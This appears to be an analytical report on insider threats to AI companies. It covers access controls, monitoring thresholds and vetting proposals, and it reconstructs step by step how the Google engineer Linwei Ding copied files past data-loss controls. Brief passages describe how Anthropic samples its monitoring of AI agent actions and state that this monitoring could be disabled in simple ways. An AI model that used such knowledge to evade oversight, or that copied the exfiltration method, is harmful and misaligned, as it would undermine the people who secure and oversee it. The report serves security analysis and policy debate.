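By August the company was checking more. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its monitors checked all the traffic from some common agent tools, but only 25 percent of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic where models used tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. Researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand.

### Making theft harder as well as visible

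Detection often comes after the act, too late to protect the weights, so its supporters usually want it alongside controls on access.

Access controls also make unusual access easier to spot in the logs. If only ten people may open a set of files, the software can flag an eleventh person's attempt without any statistical analysis. Opening unrelated code doesn't stand out at a company where any engineer may open most of the code, as Reuters reported of OpenAI.

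Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train and run leading models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. To get temporary access, an employee would need a business reason and a coworker's approval. Anthropic said large technology companies already used such controls against insider threats, and that smaller AI laboratories could afford them too.

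The February 2026 report lists ten controls on weights. A second employee must approve requests for access. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and only approved software can run on employees' machines. Software prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. People with special privileges must log in again every hour, and the company rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. The list also includes physical security keys, separation between networks, central monitoring for anomalies, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems.

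The speed limit makes a theft slower and easier to notice. If the weights fill three terabytes and the network allows no more than 10 megabits per second of outgoing traffic, copying them would take about 28 days of continuous traffic. A thief could store each number less precisely, which might cut the file to a quarter of its size and the copying time to a week, but would make the model somewhat worse. Staff would still have a week to notice the traffic.

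Two-person approval relies more on human judgment. If one employee in 1,000 is malicious and the company picks approvers at random, the chance that both the requester and the approver are malicious is about one in a million. It is more likely that an honest approver who has seen hundreds of routine requests will approve a malicious one without checking it. Requests with a specific reason and a short time limit give the approver something to check.

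Anthropic tightened these controls during 2026. It reported in August that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and increased monitoring of individual machines. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

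On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of a proposal for AI legislation. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of the weights. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

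A restricted cluster can keep code and experimental results from colleagues who have no reason to see them, but it cannot stop researchers from discussing their methods.

Amodei wants the law to require outside checks as well. Auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" would verify safety practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. To test defenses against insiders, an auditor would need to act as a dishonest employee with real credentials rather than an outside hacker. The evaluators would become insiders too, so companies would have to control and log their access like anyone else's.

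### The insiders outside Anthropic's standard

Anthropic is unusually clear about which attackers its published commitments do not cover. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models that includes protection against the theft of weights. A revision of the company's safety policy, with a listed effective date of May 14, 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the standard must stop, along with state programs that specifically target the company.

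Anthropic counts an insider as "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to those systems. An ordinary engineer with no training in espionage qualifies if the job allows such a request. The standard therefore excludes the people with the easiest route to the weights, and the insiders it does cover would first have to get around the access controls.

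The ten controls still apply to the excluded employees, and some, such as second-person approval, seem designed with them in mind. But Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop them. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company repeated the exclusion and said that no leading AI developer could yet defend against such insiders. It also published the same ten controls with the caveats on six blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell which six have weaknesses.

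Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it claims for itself. Its policy recommends that AI companies prevent any significant rise in catastrophic risk from the theft of weights, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report by the blogger thezvi. The company also plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything" before its models pass a threshold for automating AI research. It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders," both people and AI systems. The blogger judged that Anthropic was not close to having all of its planned safeguards in place.

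### Slow copying, memory and cameras

A patient thief can stay below any daily threshold. Suppose Duarte had taken three extra documents a day instead of 300 in one night. Each day would score about 0.5, and she would have all 300 after 100 working days. If the software kept updating her baseline, the thefts would gradually become part of it.

A cumulative score can catch this by adding up small departures:

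Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.25)

Each day the software adds the day's score to a running total and subtracts a small allowance, never letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alert when the total reaches 5. If daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve, this would catch Duarte after about 17 working days, when she had taken about 50 documents. The same setting would flag a typical honest colleague about once every 140 working days. Raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms but give a thief more time. Linwei Ding took files from Google over about a year, and a later section explains how he got past the company's controls.

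Photographs are harder to deal with, because a phone pointed at a screen leaves no trace on the network. The company still has a log of which documents the person opened, and it can print a faint code on each page to identify the account if a picture surfaces later. Photography is impractical for stealing weights. At 5,000 characters per screen and one byte per character, copying three terabytes would take 600 million pictures. But it works very well for a four-page description of a training method. A hidden recorder, like the one an OpenAI engineer faces charges over, also bypasses the file logs, so companies need to search the rooms where people discuss sensitive work.

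Monitoring cannot stop people from passing on what they remember. A researcher who legitimately attends a meeting can describe it to a foreign contact that evening without touching a computer. Restricting access by project would help little, because the researchers who understand a method best are usually the ones who developed it. In their case, monitoring can find at most indirect signs, such as undisclosed work for someone else.

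### Insiders who know the system, and insiders who have not acted

Monitoring is weakest against the staff who run it. An administrator may know which traffic the company samples or be able to switch off a log. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents could be disabled in simple ways, which the company described only in an unpublished version of its report. An employee of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

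Keeping sampling rates secret helps only until an insider learns them. Companies can send logs to storage that administrators cannot edit, have a separate team monitor the people who run the monitoring, and treat gaps in the records as alerts. Two-person approval holds up even better, because an employee who knows exactly how it works still needs the second person's consent.

A company can respond quickly to a breach and still be exposed for weeks. In April 2026, contractors for data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The models remained accessible for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach the weights, but two weeks would have been ample time to copy many smaller secrets.

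Supporters of nationality rules are right that, even with better software, the company would have nothing to detect in the case of Lin Yue, the hypothetical engineer whose mother needs medical treatment in Chengdu, until she acted.

The company can limit how much Lin could do next. If she needed a colleague's approval to reach the weights, had an hour of access at a time and could send data out only slowly, she could no longer steal the model in one unnoticed act. She could also truthfully tell the people threatening her that she could not get it alone, which may make her less useful to them. These limits would not stop her from describing the training methods she works on. The company would learn of the danger before she spoke only if it knew about her mother or if Lin trusted it enough to report the threats.

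## The case for vetting each person's foreign ties

Supporters of ties-based vetting want companies to ask people about their foreign ties before giving them sensitive jobs, and to base the decision on the answers rather than on citizenship. Lin Yue's employer, for example, could find out about her mother by asking. Supporters agree that a foreign state can press people through relatives, money or business, but they doubt that citizenship shows who is exposed. The Just Security article argues that companies should neither ignore the risk nor bar foreign researchers, and that agencies should judge each person by their contacts and conduct.

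### The substantive-contacts test

Supporters take their main model from the US arms-export rules. Before 2011, those rules in effect required foreign companies that received American military technology to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. The State Department changed the rules because collecting this information was burdensome and conflicted with other countries' human-rights, privacy and labor laws, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

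Under section 126.18, a foreign company may now share unclassified military technology with employees who hold another country's citizenship if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the government's online text of the rule, lists what counts:

- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
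- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- any other act that suggests the technology might be diverted

The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company must keep its screening records for five years. A security clearance from the company's own government can replace the screening.

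Nationality does not by itself prohibit access under this rule. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. If an AI company copied this test word for word, Lin would fail it for phoning home every week, and so would her colleague Chen, the US citizen with a father in Chengdu. Her colleague Zhao, the Chinese citizen whose family has moved to Canada, might fail too, because relatives who still have Chinese passports are nationals of China. A company that wanted to measure exposure to pressure would have to ask where employees' relatives live.

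The State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* call the test "a discretionary standard" and tell companies to consult the department only as a last resort. Companies need to screen only the staff who require access.

The rule covers foreign companies, so an American AI company could adopt the test but doesn't have to. Citizenship also still matters under the rules. Under certain conditions, another paragraph of section 126.18 lets companies skip the screening for regular employees who are citizens only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The contacts test is for companies whose local law prevents them from using that exemption.

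### Control plans and clearance guidelines

Employers that handle export-controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the technology and on what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends such plans for AI companies because they separate the few jobs that involve controlled technology from the many that don't.

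Vetting cannot settle every case. The policy under the arms-export rules is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so even if Zhao passed every check, the company might have to keep Zhao away from tests that try to get weapons information out of a model.

For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the directive that US officials use to decide who gets a security clearance. Its 13 guidelines include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial problems. For foreign influence, officials consider how close the applicant is to a foreign relative, which country the relative lives in and how deep the applicant's roots in the United States are. A mother abroad counts against an applicant but does not necessarily disqualify them.

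Officials resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. They generally give full clearances only to US citizens, so an AI company would apply the guidelines to many people the clearance system normally excludes.

### Five levels of sensitivity

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable foreign states by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would have a company assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level one to custodians of model weights at level five.

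Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would use only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. At levels four and five, it would also interview the person and their references. From level three, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from level four they would also have to give notice of travel. Custodians would accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company would screen people again every 18 months at level one and every 13 months at level five, and whenever someone moved to a more sensitive role or monitoring raised a concern.

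This is much more than Just Security would ask of most employees, and the completed forms could be stolen. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people. If a company collected a full questionnaire from every employee, it would hold a list of relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could use to threaten its staff. Collecting the forms only for sensitive jobs would make that list much shorter.

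### One person in three jobs

The two proposals would treat three kinds of job roughly as follows. The matching of jobs to levels is approximate.

| Job | Just Security | Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | Check of legal status and government lists | Levels 1–2: questionnaire, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| Tester of unreleased models | Review of substantive contacts | Level 3: also reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
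| Custodian of raw weights | Detailed questionnaire, adapted SEAD-4 guidelines, continuous vetting | Level 5: also interviews, travel notices, two-person control, duties after leaving |

Suppose Lin applies to work on the company's billing software. Under Just Security's proposal, the company confirms that she is allowed to work in the United States and isn't on any restricted list. It doesn't ask about her family, because someone who threatened her mother could gain little from her access.

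If she applies to test unreleased models, a reviewer asks about her contacts. She mentions the weekly calls and a yearly visit, and says she has no property or income in China. The company could reasonably hire her, log her prompts, keep her off weapons tests and tell her whom to call if anyone approaches her.

The decision is different for the job of moving raw weights, where Lin could do enormous damage. The investigator learns that her mother depends on treatment that officials could withdraw, so the company would probably turn her down and offer her other work. It would turn Chen down for the same reason. It could give the job to Zhao if export law allowed, since Zhao has no close relatives within the Chinese government's reach. Under a nationality rule, the company would have hired Chen and rejected Zhao.

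### Whether ties are nationality by another name

People born abroad have more relatives, friends and property abroad. Suppose 240 of a company's 300 Chinese-born employees have a parent or sibling in China, as do 20 of its other employees. A rule excluding everyone with close family in China would exclude 260 people, 92 percent of them Chinese-born. In practice, this would differ little from a ban by country of birth.

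Defenders can reply that a foreign tie should prompt an inquiry rather than decide its outcome. If an employee had a relative abroad, the company would ask what a foreign government could do to that relative, whether the employee had disclosed the connection, and whether the job was sensitive enough for it to matter. Employees could correct mistakes or explain their circumstances, which they could not do if the company screened by birthplace. This is a good answer only if the company carries out the inquiry. A hurried reviewer who rejects anyone with family in China is applying a rule as crude as screening by nationality.

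Even careful reviewers will find some people's backgrounds easier to check than others. An investigator in San Francisco can verify a job in Ohio with a phone call, but may get no useful answer about one in Chengdu. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. If a company resolves doubt against the applicant, as clearance officials do, missing records will count against foreigners who have nothing to hide.

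### People who lie

Vetting relies heavily on what people disclose, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about the companies he was involved with in China. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, lied to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese recruitment program, and a jury later convicted him.

Anthropic reported in a November 2026 stock-market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try, according to Constantin. In the schemes described in *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the applicant uses a stolen identity and an AI-generated profile. An accomplice in the United States or Europe receives the company laptop and installs software that lets the applicant control it from abroad. The firm advises employers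 to verify degrees and references independently and to meet people in person. Asking these applicants about foreign ties would not help, because their answers would describe the false identity.

Disclosure works better for people like Lin, who are honest but exposed. It also helps a company deal with liars. If the company discovers a hidden business, it can dismiss the employee for the false answer without having to prove a theft. But this threat is weaker than the government's, because lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime.

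### The government's offer

A company that suspects an applicant is lying has few ways to check. Intelligence agencies may know that the applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency, while the company sees only a name. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint exercises and other support, so the agencies could carry out the order without vetting anyone.

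The 120 days ended on October 3. By early December, neither the agencies nor the companies appeared to have publicly reported any vetting help, though some may be happening in secret. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but not staff vetting, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

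In the meantime, companies have built their own security teams. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that people Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies monitor its staff. These former officials know how to investigate, but they no longer have access to the government's files.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it would be enough against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's updated page, *Personnel Screening*, describes two possible routes. Companies could rely on government investigators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law, or run the five levels themselves, ideally with information from the government. The task force still calls vetting for the highest levels "an active area of research."

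Just Security favors having the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This could also ease conflicts with California's background-report law, which gives applicants rights to see reports about them. But neither Lin nor her employer could check whether the recommendation was based on a mistake.

### Checking ties by machine

Agencies have begun to use AI to check the foreign ties of researchers who want public money. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department uses software to check the lead researchers on promising grant applications. The software traces funding through layers of investors to find links to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs. The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links* reports that an official told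 a conference the process did not depend on skin color or nationality. It also reports that the tool is missing from the department's public inventory of its AI systems, so outsiders have little chance to test the official's claim.

The Pentagon turned to automated vetting because it could not keep up with its research awards. An inspector general's report from May 2025 found that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 awards, according to Military Times. If they had divided the awards and reviewed each one once in a year, they would have had about nine minutes per award. A January 2026 directive required the Pentagon's AI office to find tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring.

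AI-assisted checks have already produced errors. A House committee used AI tools for a September 2025 report on military-funded research with Chinese partners. University representatives told Military Times that the report named a state-backed Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, when it had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author affiliated with the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited work the US military had paid for.

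Human investigators have made similar errors. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said that investigators in the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2018, mistook co-authorship for direct contact and old affiliations for current ones. In about 30 percent of the campaign's 77 cases, the department accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, but often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. Software trained on records of papers and affiliations could repeat those mistakes across thousands of people.

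Supporters of automation answer that the alternative is often no check at all. In the inspector general's sample, about 80 percent of Air Force funding transactions lacked documents that could have revealed problematic relationships. David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for security clearances, said that automated tools help analysts find what matters among many duplicate alerts but that people must judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would have AI check the organizations listed on disclosure forms against blacklists and have people inspect the results.

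AI companies can avoid much of this problem by vetting fewer people. If 50 employees could move raw weights, one investigator could spend about a week a year on each, long enough to ask Lin where her mother lives and what a foreign official could take away from her.

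## The Google engineer case, step by step

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, wrote software for the data centers where Google trains its AI models. While he worked at Google, he copied more than a thousand confidential documents to a personal account and started a company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts in August, and both sides have appealed.

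Court records date almost every step, so it is possible to ask what each screening approach would have shown Google at the time. Ding's lawyers did not dispute the main events. They told the jury that he had taken notes and started a business in China, but argued that the two were unconnected.

### Hiring and the green card, 2019 to 2021

Ding, a Chinese citizen, finished college in Dalian in 2010 and moved to California at 23. He took a master's degree, worked for two American chip-design firms and bought a townhouse near San Francisco, according to The Wire China, a business publication that covered his trial at length. He started at Google on May 13, 2019. His employment agreement barred him from outside work related to Google's business.

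A full ban on hiring Chinese nationals would have prevented this theft, because Google would have turned Ding away. The narrower rule, which bars Chinese nationals only from jobs that handle model weights, would not have kept him out of his job, because he worked on data-center software. The secrets he took concerned chips, servers and the programs that coordinate them.

Ding became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint. He was then no longer a foreign person under export law, so an export-law check would have treated him like a US citizen when he began copying files in 2022.

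A reviewer who looked into his foreign ties in 2019 would probably have passed him. He may well have had relatives in China, but prosecutors described no Chinese business interest from that time. The ties that mattered began in August 2020, when he started talking over WeChat to Julian Li, a recruiter in China. The conversation lapsed, then resumed in May 2021, when he sent Li a résumé. By early 2022 Li had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little result. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research, and another company worried that he knew only Google's in-house systems. Google could not see these messages, and looking for another job is not misconduct.

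### The first uploads, May to August 2022

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. On Saturday, May 21, Ding uploaded 129 documents from his work laptop to his personal account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, and prosecutors later called 55 of them trade secrets.

In June, Ding received an offer from Rongshu of 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. He accepted. In August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but did not cover a person's knowledge after they left the job. At the time, he had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

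He never told Google about Rongshu. If Google had rescreened its staff on the SL5 Task Force's draft schedule, it would have asked him about outside work at least once before the end of 2023. His later conduct suggests that he would have lied, and Google would have needed another source to catch him.

Google did have evidence of his conduct from the first day, because its systems recorded the uploads.

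### Why the copying set off no alarm

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's defenses. Software monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of the network. Google also logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and analysts regularly searched a database of badge scans, login locations and authentication records for signs of malicious activity.

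Ding got files past these defenses in three steps:

1. He opened a document on Google's internal network and copied its text, or a screenshot of it, into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop.
2. He converted the note into a PDF.
3. He uploaded the PDF from Google's network to his personal Google account.

A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying the material as Google's, according to *USA v. Ding*, a case log by the legal news service Law360. The PDF was a new file, so a filter that checked for a label on the original would have found nothing. Text fingerprints might still have caught the passages he pasted, but probably not the 4,374 screenshots among his uploads. His personal account was on a Google service, so traffic to it from inside Google might not have stood out.

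The method disguised what the files were but not how many he sent, when, or where they went. A rule that counted documents moving from a work laptop to a personal account, whatever their contents, would have counted 129 on May 21, 2022. Such a rule would also flag employees saving their own tax forms, so it would have worked only if Google had enough analysts to review the alerts.

Google's access controls were little help. Prosecutors said Google limited the secrets to employees whose work related to them. The defense told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). With that many people allowed in, nobody had a reason to notice Ding reading them. His lawyers used this number to argue that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect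 the documents, as the law requires for trade secrets. They also said some documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential." The jury rejected the legal argument. But if the labels were as unreliable as the defense said, a filter that depended on them would have missed some documents even if Ding had copied them in the ordinary way.

### Five months in China and a second start-up

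Ding flew to China on October 29, 2022, and stayed until March 25, 2023. From December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. After the release of ChatGPT, he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a language model. They asked investors for $5 million to $8 million and advertised Ding's work at Google.

The trip was another possible warning sign. Google told employees to report remote work abroad, and it automatically limited the network access of anyone traveling to China. Prosecutors did not say whether Ding had reported the trip. An honest employee might spend five months in China to look after a parent, so the travel alone proved little. The travel and several hundred uploads to a personal account would together have justified a closer look.

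Several large investors met Ding and Yuan in April 2023 and declined to invest. One, Sinovation Ventures, said the pitch left out many technical points. At trial, prosecutor Molly Priedeman argued that Ding uploaded more documents when investors wanted more detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The thefts that prosecutors charged ended on April 17, the day Rongshu's chief executive introduced Ding to investors as chief technology officer. Ding's last upload of that period was on May 2.

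He left Rongshu in late April and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It planned to develop software that divides AI model training among thousands of chips, which was close to his job at Google. Prosecutors said he had founded it by May 30, 2023, when he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. He formally incorporated it in October.

The application left traces on his work laptop. On August 19 he uploaded a demonstration video from the laptop to his personal account and made it public to anyone with the link. The laptop's logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said the video showed Google's technology. They also said Ding had listed a Google vice president as a reference, created an email account in the vice president's name, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. Nobody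 established whether the call took place. A company that allowed only approved software on its laptops, as Anthropic says it does, could have blocked the program.

MiraclePlus accepted him. In November he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials at a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. On November 24 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing and said on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform of that size. The next day MiraclePlus published his biography, including his work at Google.

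Until then, vetting Ding's ties had depended almost entirely on his honesty. Now anyone who searched for his name in Chinese could have found Zhisuan. Google might have found the company a few weeks earlier in a database of Chinese businesses, if the company's entry listed him.

In December Ding prepared an application to a Shanghai talent program, one of the state recruitment schemes that Grassley and Banks described in their letter. He wrote that his product would help China's computing infrastructure match the international level. Vetting of researchers often includes questions about talent programs, but Ding had finished the copying seven months earlier.

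### What alerted Google, and when

Google first noticed one of Ding's uploads in early December 2023. On December 2, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. Prosecutors did not explain why Google caught this upload after missing the earlier ones. The employee information may have given the software or the analysts something to recognize.

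On December 8, Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he thought Ding was not in the office. Ding said that he had saved the files as evidence of his work, that he wasn't leaving and that he had no other job. He signed a statement saying that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any Google information. Fuller closed the case.

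Google's entry records showed Ding in his California office that same day. A former intern of his who still worked at Google had scanned Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8 to make it look as though he was there. Google had an automatic warning for a badge scan in one place and a login in another, but prosecutors did not say whether it went off. Even without the warning, comparing the badge record with the dark room in the video would have raised an obvious question about whether he was really in California.

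The investigator could also have searched further back in the logs. Ana Duarte, the invented engineer who copied 300 files before a laptop change, gave an explanation much like Ding's, and hers was true. A company can't tell a true explanation from a false one by asking, but it can check whether the person has done the same thing before. Google's logs already held a year of Ding's uploads. His signed statement added nothing to them because it was only his own word.

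Closing the case gave Ding three more weeks. On December 14 he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He must therefore have downloaded them after swearing that he had deleted everything.

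On December 29 someone tipped Google off about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. Investigators then watched the security footage and saw the other employee using his badge. The tip came from outside the monitoring system, 19 months after the first upload. Accounts that mention only the presentation omit the alert that Google had already received and cleared.

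A standard review of departing staff might not have done better. One that covered the 30 days before Ding resigned would have found the December 2 upload but none of the documents he had taken in 2022 and early 2023. It would have had to go back at least eight months to find any of those documents, and a year and a half to find all of them.

Google recovered the laptop on January 4, 2024, and the FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight.

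### How many files he took

Reports give very different figures for the theft, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | First indictment, March 2024 | Confidential files uploaded from May 2022 to May 2023 |
| More than 1,000 files | Second indictment, February 2025 | The same uploads, after further investigation |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Trial | The same uploads, in the government's final count |
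| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | Trial | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 66 files | Trial | The separate upload of December 2, 2023 |

The first total comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), and some news reports were still repeating it in September 2026. The "more than two thousand pages" in the department's press release are the alleged trade secrets, about a sixth of the pages Ding copied. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a total of 14,000 files, but 14,000 is almost certainly the number of pages.

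Experts disagreed about how useful the documents would have been, which the figures don't measure. Prosecutors' experts said the documents would let a competitor skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. A defense expert said nobody could replicate Google's technology from them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone.

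### From indictment to verdict

A grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, 2024, on four counts of trade-secret theft. Eleven months later it replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

The new charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his thefts would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. His lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss them, arguing that no government had sponsored the thefts. Chhabria refused in June 2025, ruling that the statute doesn't require sponsorship or even that the thief hand anything over, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit could be strategic or reputational, but it had to go to the Chinese state. Intending to help China as a country, or to enrich himself with money the state offered, would not be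 enough. Chhabria already called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the state.

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors told the jury that it was not a crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed. In June 2026, Chhabria rejected a defense claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

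On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government. Articles from that winter describe the case this way, but the later ruling made that description outdated.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

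Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on June 29, 2026. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts failed because Ding had taken the trade secrets by April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he could have planned to work with those bodies as early as May 2022. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reported that at a hearing in June, Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

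Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files while seeking state customers. His intent that month would count if the download was itself a theft. But Chhabria did not see how Ding could commit a new theft by moving files he had already stolen to another device, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Chhabria added that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

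In his August 20 order, Chhabria wrote that no rational jury could conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his further reasons. Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By the autumn of 2023, in Chhabria's view, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

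The ruling concerns what prosecutors could prove about Ding's intent, so the Chinese state may still have stood to gain. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon. But none of the prosecutors' theories involved a threat to Ding or his family, the danger that supporters of nationality rules stress. He wanted to run a company, and the investors he could reach were in China.

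### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. Chhabria said that a sentence without prison would not reflect the seriousness of the crime or deter others. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

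At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort." In an order twelve days earlier, he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The record gives some support to both descriptions. Ding copied documents methodically for almost a year, but he made little progress in turning them into a business, and his lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct.

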